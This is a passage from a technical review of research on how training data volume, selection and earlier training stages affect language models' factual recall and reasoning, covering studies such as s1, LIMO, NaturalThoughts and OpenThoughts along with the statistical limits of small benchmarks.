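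Teaching a model whole passages takes far more text. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on rewritten versions of 200 Wikipedia passages and tested it without the passages. It scored 31.3% before training, 58.2% with five rewrites per passage (the number used in an earlier method called SEAL) and 70.7% with 27. With 3,200 rewrites per passage, based on prompts for explanations, case studies, discussions and other forms, it scored 91.3%, nearly the same as the 91.4% it scored when it could read the passage. Those rewrites came to about 120 million tokens, or 600,000 for each passage of roughly 150 tokens. But 22 million tokens already gave 87.7%, so most of the text added only 3.6 points.

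The variety of the training text matters as well as its volume. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own ways to study each document, such as linking facts or quizzing itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting text and tested it on 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. The three methods that generate new text each produced about 4 billion words.

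| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Varied study texts | 66.3% |
| No training, documents in the prompt | 65.9% |

Four billion words is more than a million per test question, though the documents also contain many facts that the test does not cover. The gains from paraphrasing levelled off early here, and *Continually self-improving AI* also reports that repeated rephrasing soon loses its value. But plain rephrasing reached 86.9% in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Rephrasing may work better for their questions because each answer is a phrase from a short passage.

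*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes expanding 1.3 million tokens of source text to 455 million by having GPT-4 write about the relations between the people, places and ideas in it. Accuracy rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the generated text. Training on all the generated text gave 80% of the accuracy gain that came from having the source documents available at test time.

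This method continues pre-training on documents and has little in common with tuning on a few chat examples. Lin and colleagues also needed something closer to pre-training when they added more Wikipedia articles. With ordinary fine-tuning settings, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in a much larger amount of general pre-training text. This evidence counts against the claim that models can acquire facts only during their original pre-training. It supports a weaker claim, that storing many facts reliably takes training that resembles pre-training in its volume, variety and settings.

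### From storage to recall and reasoning

A model may have stored a fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. A direct question might be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and its reverse "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

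GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% without writing out intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if a model succeeded on either storage task, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Even so, the results show that a model can gain a lot without learning any new facts.

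Calderon and colleagues expect post-training to help with recall, and the tuning experiments support this. Changing the examples produced the ten-point gain on maybe-known facts, and the multi-hop-tuned model scored higher on Facts100 before it had learned any of the events. The evidence that tuning affects factual knowledge is clearest for recall.

The 37-point lead with the event in the prompt suggests that tuning can also improve reasoning with facts. But facts learned through tuning seem harder to reason with than facts in the prompt. After tuning on the events, the multi-hop-tuned model scored 81 on direct questions, close to its 86 with the event in the prompt, but only 55 on multi-hop questions, compared with 71. Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness, even when they trained on reasoning examples and tested only on questions the model could answer reliably with the facts in its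 prompt.

Results from training on rewritten documents are less consistent. On questions about company finances, Lin and colleagues' best model scored 26.8%, compared with 44.4% for a base model with the documents in its prompt. They attribute the gap to reasoning, but it was about as wide on questions that mainly require finding information, where the two models scored 66.2% and 84.7% respectively. Tang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on multi-hop questions about 609 articles from 60.9% to 86.6%, without showing it the articles at test time. So varied training text can make stored facts usable in reasoning, although the high starting score suggests that many of the questions needed no new facts.

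## Reasoning from a thousand examples or a million

In early 2025, two teams reported that training an ordinary chat model on about a thousand examples could make it strong at competition mathematics. This was similar to LIMA's result, but for a much harder skill. Larger studies later found that scores kept rising beyond 500,000 examples.

All of these studies use supervised fine-tuning, mostly on reasoning traces from a teacher model. The small-data results depend largely on scores from the 2024 AIME contest, which has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

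### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half were mathematics problems from websites, and the rest came from sources ranging from science olympiads to Stanford's doctoral exam in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The team then reduced the set in stages.

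| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions and generate traces | 59,029 |
| Drop questions on which the Gemini service returned an error | 54,116 |
| Drop questions with formatting faults, such as missing images | 51,581 |
| Drop questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer | 24,496 |
| Sample across subject areas, favouring long traces | 1,000 |

The final thousand also includes 384 examples that the team took directly from sources it trusted. The team did not require correct answers, because it wanted to capture the process of reasoning. A grading model marked only 53.6% of the thousand as correct.

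The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. At test time, when the model was about to stop reasoning, the software replaced the stop with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This added two more problems, for a score of 56.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 44.6%.

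Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model was exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pre-training and that their thousand examples merely activate it, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. But they started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned on more than a million supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. The experiment therefore shows that a thousand examples can add long reasoning to an assistant that is already good at mathematics, but not that a thousand are enough after pre-training alone.

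#### A random thousand did much worse

The team also tuned the same model on other selections from its pool. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
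| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

Shrinking the set at random lowered the AIME score by 16.6 points, and choosing the examples carefully recovered 13.3 of those points. The amount of data therefore mattered when the selection method stayed the same, and the recovery does not show that the other 58,000 examples were worthless.

The best selection also depended on the test. The thousand examples with the longest traces gave the highest score on GPQA Diamond (59.6) but the lowest on MATH500 (90.4).

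The small set was certainly cheaper. Training on it took 7 processor-hours, compared with 394 for the full set.

### What thirty problems can show

Muennighoff and colleagues say that training on the full pool "does not offer substantial gains" over their selection. On AIME, the two scores differ by one problem, 16 against 15. If *p* is the true score and *n* the number of problems, the standard error of a measured score is

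√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is 9.1 points when *p* is 50% and *n* is 30.

The team drew new sets of 30 from the AIME problems 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and compared the two models on each set. The 95% interval for the full dataset's advantage runs from −13 to +20 points, so the experiment did not detect a gain from more data but could easily have missed a large one.

The interval for the difference between the thousand random examples and the thousand chosen ones runs from −27 to −3, so the benefit of selection is better supported. However, the team drew only one random set, and the interval does not account for variation between draws.

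The larger tests give narrower intervals for the full set's advantage, from −6.6 to +8.6 on GPQA Diamond and from −2.6 to +2.2 on MATH500. The MATH500 result is weaker evidence than it looks that more data added little, because training on the chosen thousand examples had already brought the model to 93%, leaving few problems on which it could improve.

A test would need far more problems to settle the question. When two models both score near 50% on *n* problems and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/*n*). Reducing it to 2.5 points, so that a five-point gain would equal two standard errors, takes 800 problems. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same problems.

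Sampling more answers to the same 30 problems helps only up to a point. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is *q*, which varies from problem to problem, and it answers each problem *k* times. The variance of its average score is then

[Var(*q*) + E(*q*(1 − *q*))/*k*]/*n*.

If the chances of solving each problem are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one answer per problem to 5.6 with 16. More answers per problem cannot reduce it below 5.3, because the 30 problems are a small sample of those the competition could have set.

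Differences in testing can affect scores as much as chance does. Muennighoff and colleagues scored the untuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 26.7% on AIME, using the model's most probable answer to each problem. LIMO, the other small-data study, averaged the scores of 16 sampled answers per problem and reported 16.5% for the same model.

### LIMO: 817 problems from tens of millions

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) began with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed. They then sampled across areas of mathematics, which reduced the set to 817 problems.

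They gathered solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, and kept those with correct answers. They read these together and settled on three marks of a good solution: more detail at the difficult steps, explanations that build up gradually, and frequent checking. They then used rules and a language model to choose the solution for each problem.

Tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 817 examples raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1% and its MATH500 score from 79.4% to 94.8%. In July 2025, the project replaced the original examples with a new set of 800, according to its code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). In the revised paper, the new model scores 63.3% on the 2024 AIME. The difference between the two versions' AIME scores is about one standard error, so it may not mean much.

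The repository also gives the original model's score on the 2025 AIME, 44.6%. Those problems appeared after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so they could not have been in the model's pre-training data. The score may be lower than the 2024 one because that data included some of the 2024 problems, but the 2025 problems may also have been harder for the model, and chance could account for much of the gap.

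Ye and colleagues propose that a few examples can elicit complex reasoning if pre-training has supplied the necessary knowledge and the examples demonstrate how to use it. They call the amount of data required the elicitation threshold, and they believe it depends on those two conditions, not on how hard the task is. To test the first condition, they tuned an older Qwen model on the same examples, and it did far worse.

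#### Comparisons with 100,000 examples

The paper's abstract reports a 40.5-point improvement across ten benchmarks. That is the difference between LIMO's average of 72.8 and the 32.3 averaged by a model tuned on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The untuned model averaged 49.9, so tuning on the NuminaMath examples made it worse. LIMO scored 22.9 points higher than the untuned model.

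The comparison with NuminaMath is weak evidence about quantity, because its solutions are a different kind of text from LIMO's long, self-checking ones. OpenThoughts-114k is a better comparison, because its 114,000 examples include long traces from DeepSeek-R1. Ye and colleagues tuned a model on that set, and it scored 50.2% on AIME and averaged 58.3 on the ten benchmarks. But the set also contains code, science and puzzles, and they may not have found the best settings for the model. Its score on elementary-school mathematics fell from 56.7 to 39.0, and a lack of curation alone can't easily explain that drop.

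#### Better solutions and harder problems

To test how solution quality affects tuning, Ye and colleagues took 500 of their problems and sorted the available solutions into five levels. Solutions at the lowest level only list steps, while those at the highest explain the steps fully and check the results. Models tuned on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those tuned on the worst, and about 12 points higher on MATH500. The MATH500 result is the stronger evidence because that test has 500 problems, far more than AIME.

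The problems were the same at every level, so the solutions must account for the gap. But better solutions were also more thorough, and the models tuned on them wrote longer responses with more words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from clear explanation, checking or length.

The second experiment varied the problems and used DeepSeek-R1 to solve them all. There were three sets of 500 problems: easy ones from MATH, the collection MATH500 is drawn from, harder ones from MATH, and problems from past AIME contests. Tuning on the AIME set gave a score of 51.5% on the 2024 AIME, about 16 points higher than tuning on the easy set.

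Past AIME problems resemble the test, so similarity could explain part of that gain. Ye and colleagues reply that the model trained on them also did best on MATH500, with 91.2%, although the other two training sets came from MATH itself. Harder problems also produce longer traces, so difficulty and length rose together here too.

The easy set may tell us more about the hypothesis. The model tuned on it scored about 35%, roughly double the untuned model's score. Five hundred easy problems can hardly have taught the mathematics needed for AIME, so the model must have learned from the traces a way of working that let it use mathematics it already knew.

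### What one example costs

A thousand reasoning traces contain much more text than a thousand chat responses. Traces in a later collection, OpenThoughts3, average about 11,600 tokens in a random sample of 12,000. A thousand traces of that length would total nearly 12 million tokens, 15 times the size of LIMA's tuning set.

Selecting each example took still more work. For every example that Muennighoff and colleagues kept, Gemini wrote 59 traces, and the two Qwen models made about 100 attempts, which a third model graded. Ye and colleagues started with more than 12,000 problems for each one they kept. As with AlpaGasus, the number of examples doesn't include this work.

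### NaturalThoughts: no plateau at 500,000

*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) tested quantity more directly by drawing random sets of different sizes from one source. The questions came from a collection of 2.8 million on subjects from engineering to history, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are broad exams with about 12,000 and 26,500 questions respectively.

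| Random examples | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 21.9 | 36.9 |
| 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 | 44.7 |
| 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 | 50.3 |
| 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 | 53.5 |

The first thousand examples produced almost half of the total gain, and the next 499,000 produced the rest. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples added only 1.7 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 3.9, so someone who stopped at 10,000 might reasonably have concluded too early that the curve was flattening.

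Li and colleagues describe performance as unsaturated at 500,000 examples, which is true of the average but not of every test. SuperGPQA scores barely changed after 100,000 examples, and the test has so many questions that this is unlikely to be chance. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score that stayed flat was MMLU-Pro, which went from 62.7 to 62.3 while the other three rose.

#### The random controls

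The team also tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the LIMO examples and on the s1 questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1. These models averaged 42.4 and 44.9 respectively on the same four tests. The model tuned on a random thousand examples from NaturalThoughts averaged 44.7, so neither elaborate selection clearly beat a random draw from a good general pool. The tests favour general questions, though, and only one is purely mathematical.

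At 10,000 examples, the best filter for selecting from NaturalThoughts raised the average score by 1.2 points over random selection. It kept questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning gave different answers, a sign of difficulty. At 500,000 examples, the same filter did 1.8 points worse than random selection and no better than it had at 100,000. A researcher who used only this filter would have seen a plateau that did not occur with random selection from the same pool.

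Tuning on 10,000 examples spread evenly over subject areas gave an average score of 42.4, lower than tuning on the random thousand. An even spread also did badly in s1, where it left the AIME score at the untuned model's level. Subject variety seems to be a poor predictor of how useful reasoning data will be.

### OpenThoughts: gains to about a million

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to design the OpenThoughts3 dataset. In most of them, they changed one step in how they made the data, then tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples.

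Choosing questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's response, beat random choice by about 4 to 6 points on average, but choosing among the answers did not help. In mathematics, training on only the answers that a GPT model judged correct gave an average score of 40.0, while a random half of the answers gave 41.6 and all 63,200 gave 41.9. Incorrect traces evidently do little harm, which fits s1's success with a set in which nearly half the answers were wrong.

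They then combined the best steps into 1.2 million examples of mathematics, code and science. The table gives scores for models tuned on different amounts of this data.

| Test | Untuned | 12,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 40.7 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

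The last twelvefold increase in examples added 14.7 points on AIME and one point on MATH500. The data and models are the same for both, so the difference comes from the tests. A model that already solves 89% of the problems in MATH500 has little room to improve, and researchers who relied on that test alone would have concluded that 100,000 examples were enough.

Guha and colleagues also report that more tuning data did not improve scores on a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The untuned model scored 12.7% and the final model 10.2%. The curve was flat because the questions were too hard for a model of this size, however it was tuned. Much stronger models have since done well on the full exam.

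Some of the early rise on GPQA Diamond probably comes from format. The untuned model scored 24.6%, about what guessing among four options would give, but Li and colleagues measured 34.1% for the same model. Roughly ten points of the apparent gain may therefore come from how the test was run.

The programming scores rise less regularly, gaining three points from one step up in the size of the set and 21 from the next. Guha and colleagues saw similar jumps elsewhere, and variation between repeated training runs on the same data did not fully explain them. They also changed the training settings with the size of the set. With 1,000 examples, they made seven passes in batches of 96, or about 73 updates. Kopiczko and colleagues got their best results from many more passes over small sets, so the low end of these curves may understate what a thousand examples can do.

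#### How large is a million?

The 1.2 million examples cover only roughly 75,000 questions, because the teacher answered each question 16 times. In experiments with a fixed total of 31,600 examples, using fewer questions with more answers each worked about as well as using more questions.

Measured in tokens, however, the set is very large. At 11,600 tokens per trace, it would hold about 14 billion tokens, and five passes would bring the total to 70 billion, more than the 50 billion used for mid-training in *ReMiT*. Whatever the stage is called, supervised fine-tuning on this scale is hard to describe as a minor adjustment to a finished model.

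The resulting model has 7 billion parameters and scored 69.0% on the 2024 AIME, higher than both s1 and LIMO, which have 32 billion. All of these scores are now out of date and are useful mainly for comparing data sets.

Results from the OpenThoughts project also cast doubt on LIMO's advantage over the project's earlier set of 114,000 examples. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the model they tuned on that set averaged 70.4 on the 2024 AIME, MATH500 and another competition, AMC 2023, while LIMO averaged 81.3. Guha and colleagues report a mathematics average of 83.7 for their own 32-billion-parameter model tuned on the larger set. The two teams tested differently, so these results do not show that the larger set was better, but they do suggest that the model Ye and colleagues tuned on it was a weak comparison for LIMO.

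### Agents at 100,000 examples

By June 2026, the OpenThoughts team had extended the work to agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. Each example in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, with a record of the steps a teacher model took to complete it. The team compared task sources and filters on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 examples at a time, then scaled up with Qwen3-32B.

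The source of the tasks mattered most. Scores on 100 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to about 32% across 95 sources. Filtering mattered less. Keeping tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long responses raised the average score on three tests from 14.1 with random selection to 17.4. But keeping tasks with short responses also raised it, to 16.0, so difficulty alone may not explain the benefit.

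The team tried two ways of expanding its 10,000 examples to 100,000. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped improving scores at about 31,600 examples. In the second approach, the team took the smallest source of tasks, 997 problems about a cryptocurrency platform, and rewrote them into more than 21,000 reworded or harder versions. Scores kept rising when these were included.

| Test | 31,600 examples | 100,000 examples |
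|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 48.0 | 55.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | 21.2 | 26.2 |

The plateau came from repeating tasks, and simply adding sources did not remove it. Going from four sources to eight made no reliable difference, and going to 16 lowered all three scores.

The caution about AIME applies here too, because with about 100 tasks, the choice of tasks gives each score a standard error of close to five points. The team's published errors are under two points, but they reflect repeated runs on the same tasks. Neither gain in the table would be convincing alone, but a third test also improved, which makes a real gain more likely. Raoof and colleagues did not go beyond 100,000 examples, so it is unknown where the gains would stop, and they did not vary the family of the starting model.

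### Why a thousand sometimes looks like enough

Some curves are flat because scores are already near the test's maximum, but a larger or better starting model also needs to learn less from the data. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Increasing the data from 1,000 random examples to 100,000 raised its average by 3.0 points, from 68.5 to 71.4, compared with 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model with 1,000 examples still scored far higher than the smaller one with 500,000.

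s1 and LIMO combined several conditions that favour a small set. They started from a 32-billion-parameter model that was already strong in mathematics, chose problems it found hard, and tested it on similar ones. The scaling studies mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a wider range of subjects. A thousand examples could bring the first kind of model close to its limit and still leave the second kind far from its own.

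The source of the examples can matter more than their number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.3 on MATH500 whether it was tuned on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 or 500,000 random ones from NaturalThoughts. Li and colleagues, who created NaturalThoughts, attribute its slower gains in mathematics to questions that don't resemble competition problems. On GPQA Diamond, 10,000 NaturalThoughts examples gave a higher score than the 10,000 from OpenThoughts3, 37.6 against 33.9.

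#### The trace itself

Changing only the teacher can have a large effect. Guha and colleagues compared versions of s1's thousand examples with traces from different models.

| Teacher for the same 1,000 questions | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 40.0 | 87.0 | 51.5 |

The DeepSeek-R1 version scored 60.0% on the 2025 AIME and the Gemini version 26.7%, although the two tied on the 2024 problems. A stronger model is sometimes a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on several of their tests. When Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers for agents, GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the tasks themselves but was the worst teacher.

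Much of the traces' benefit in mathematics seems to come from their long, self-correcting form. Guha and colleagues removed self-reflection from 12,000 traces, cutting their average length from 11,600 tokens to about 300. A model tuned on the shortened traces scored 5.0% on AIME, compared with 34.0% for one tuned on the full traces and 15.0% for the untuned model. Cutting so much text must also have removed solution steps, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of self-reflection alone.

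For science questions, the traces matter less. Li and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only the teacher's final answers and got 34.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 37.6% with full traces and 29.0% without tuning. The answer-only model's responses were about 27 times shorter than those of the model tuned on full traces.

#### Activation or new skill?

Muennighoff et al. and Ye et al. think the traces activate reasoning that pre-training supplied, but Li et al. think a teacher's traces can add elements of reasoning that the student did not have.

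The activation view explains why tuning on easy problems and wrong answers works so well, since neither could teach much mathematics. It explains the long rise to a million examples less well, although a model might need many examples to use an existing skill reliably. The view that tuning builds new skills explains the long rise, but a thousand examples seem too few to build several skills and produce almost half of the gain.

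Repeated sampling from the untuned model could help tell them apart. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from the untuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and scored the most common one, but the result still fell short of s1. However, voting may understate what the model could solve, as with LLaMA 7B on GSM8K. Counting the problems it solved at least once would have been more informative, particularly on AIME, where a three-digit answer is hard to guess.

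## The same reasoning data on different starting models

One way to test whether reasoning data teaches a skill or mostly activates an existing one is to tune models with different earlier training on the same data. If the data teaches the skill, any two models of the same size should end up about equally good at it, but if the data mostly activates the skill, the result should depend on what each model had already learned.

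### LIMO's examples on an older model

Ye and colleagues also tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on LIMO's 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on the 2024 AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, while LIMO, which was tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The two starting models have the same design and number of parameters, and Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen2.5's better pre-training data, particularly in mathematics and code.

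The gap is good evidence that the examples are not enough by themselves. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, because Alibaba had already post-trained both models as chat assistants, and that post-training also differed. The examples may also suit Qwen2.5 better. Ye and colleagues chose the problems with the help of a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, and some of their candidate solutions came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself. Much of the difference existed before either model was tuned on these examples. Qwen2.5 already scored 79.4% on MATH500, 19 points more than Qwen1.5 scored after the tuning.

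Alibaba's technical reports on Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 show how hard it is to separate pre-training from post-training. Qwen2's pre-training already included instruction data covering many tasks. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba increased pre-training from 7 trillion tokens to 18 trillion, added the data behind its specialised mathematics and programming models, and used earlier chat models to write synthetic text on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Qwen2.5's post-training data also included worked mathematics solutions. Without knowing the share of each kind of data, outsiders cannot work out how much of the 47-point gap on AIME came from ordinary text.

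### Reasoning data in pre-training

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, avoided this problem by pre-training the starting models themselves. Each of the four models had 8 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. One model saw only a general collection of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with worked answers. One of these models used the 1.2 million long traces of OpenThoughts3, another used a much larger and more varied collection of uneven quality, and the third used both. They then tuned all four models on the OpenThoughts3 traces. The tests after tuning were harder than those before it, so scores are comparable only within a column.

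| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average before tuning | Average after tuning | Mathematics after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 42.8 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 55.0 | 37.3 | 50.5 |
| Large varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 | 60.8 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 64.7 |

After identical tuning, the best and worst models were 21 points apart. The model in the second row was trained on the same examples in both stages, and the earlier exposure added seven points. But that exposure amounted to 200 billion tokens, so the model must have been trained on the traces many times over before tuning began.

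The last two models had the same average before tuning and differed by four points afterward. A base model's test scores can therefore not reflect something that affects how much it gains from tuning.

Akter and colleagues also gave the first model twice as much tuning data to see whether it could catch up. Its average reached 34.0, still three points below the weakest of the others, and they conclude that tuning cannot make up for a weak foundation. Doubling the data once is a limited test of that claim, because the other models had 200 billion extra tokens of reasoning data. With more doublings, the first model might well have scored higher than the second, though probably not higher than the fourth.

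Reinforcement learning did not close the gap either. Afterward, the fourth model scored 45.2% on the 2024 AIME and the first scored 12.3%. The first model's average across MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell from 47.1 before tuning to 38.9 at the end, while the fourth model's rose from 54.5 to 64.9. The test before tuning included solved examples in the prompt, which may explain some of the first model's fall. But post-training may also have made the first model worse at using what it knew, which would explain part of the final gap.

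### Changing Llama before reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this training to two base models with 3 billion parameters each, using the same problems and settings. Qwen2.5's responses grew longer and more accurate. Llama 3.2 began giving a boxed answer immediately and then repeating itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

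The team then mid-trained Llama in various ways before applying the same reinforcement learning. With 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains after reinforcement learning, while FineMath-4plus led to small ones, although both had raised the base model's scores by similar amounts. Giving a tenth of the mixture to long reasoning traces helped further but made reinforcement learning unstable. A checkpoint mid-trained on 100 billion tokens did better after reinforcement learning than one mid-trained on 70 billion, even though the two had scored about the same before it.

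The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text, followed by 20 billion that included questions and worked answers. The first stage raised Llama's average on four mathematics tests from 10.6 to 21.7, and the long-trace version of the second raised it to 23.5. After reinforcement learning, this version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. Both models received the same reinforcement learning, so the earlier training must account for Llama's improvement. But some of the added questions came from collections built around GSM8K and MATH, so the training data included test-like problems as well as general mathematical text.

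#### Habits of checking and backtracking

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect from a much smaller intervention in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained the same two base models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

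Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviors that appear in successful attempts, so they first trained Llama to do the same by briefly tuning it on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet backtracked. Llama then matched or passed Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Tuning on solutions with wrong answers worked just as well. Tuning on placeholder text of the same length did not help, which rules out longer responses as the explanation.

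Because those examples came from the game itself, the team also tried more general text. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the habits, then had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite each group as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set held 8.3 million tokens. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after training on the set with the habits, but only a little after training on the set without them. This control is strong because the two sets matched in format and amount of mathematics. However, the set with the habits was not ordinary web text, since a stronger model had rewritten every page.

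In these experiments, whether a model checked its work and backtracked determined how much it could learn later. This complicates the style claim. Checking and backtracking look like matters of form, and a small amount of text taught them, but they doubled the score that further training could reach.

### When a base model has already seen instructions

OctoThinker shows how much mid-training can blur the distinction between a base model and a tuned one. Instruction-following examples made up a tenth of the last 20 billion tokens of its mid-training. That is 2 billion tokens, about 2,700 times the size of LIMA's tuning set, yet its makers still call the result a base model. If someone tuned this model on 1,000 examples and got a good assistant, the few-examples claim would appear to hold, but the assistant's quality would be partly due to those 2 billion tokens of similar material rather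 than to raw text.

You can't tell much about a training stage from whether it is called pre-training or fine-tuning. Gandhi and colleagues describe training on their 8.3 million tokens as pre-training, although a thousand OpenThoughts3 traces contain more text and training on those is called fine-tuning. In both cases the model learns to predict the next token of a worked solution.

The hypothesis can mean that abilities come from any training before post-training (the weak reading), or that they come from general text that nobody wrote or selected to teach them (the strong reading). A developer can make the weak reading true of almost any ability by moving the tuning data to an earlier stage. Researchers can test the strong reading by starting from a model checkpoint taken before mid-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did, or by using models whose entire training history is known.

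### Models with a known history

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* offers a fairly pure case, using chess. It pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, with no explanations or worked solutions. The models then went through the same fine-tuning on reasoning traces, written as possible continuations of the game, and reinforcement learning on puzzles. The researchers varied the models' size and the number of games across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

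A model's pre-training loss predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model followed the same pattern when the researchers varied its pre-training from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. In chess, at least, plain records of games prepared a model for later training in reasoning, which supports the strong reading.

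In the same study, that support is weaker for hard puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced wrong ones. Tuning data can also matter when the starting model stays the same. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes chess experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, which initially played poorly. Tuning on single best moves and tuning on longer lines of play led to similar strength after reinforcement learning, but only tuning on longer lines produced reasoning that agreed with the chosen move.

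Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had even tighter control. They generated arithmetic word problems with a set number of operations and pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, and measured pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds.

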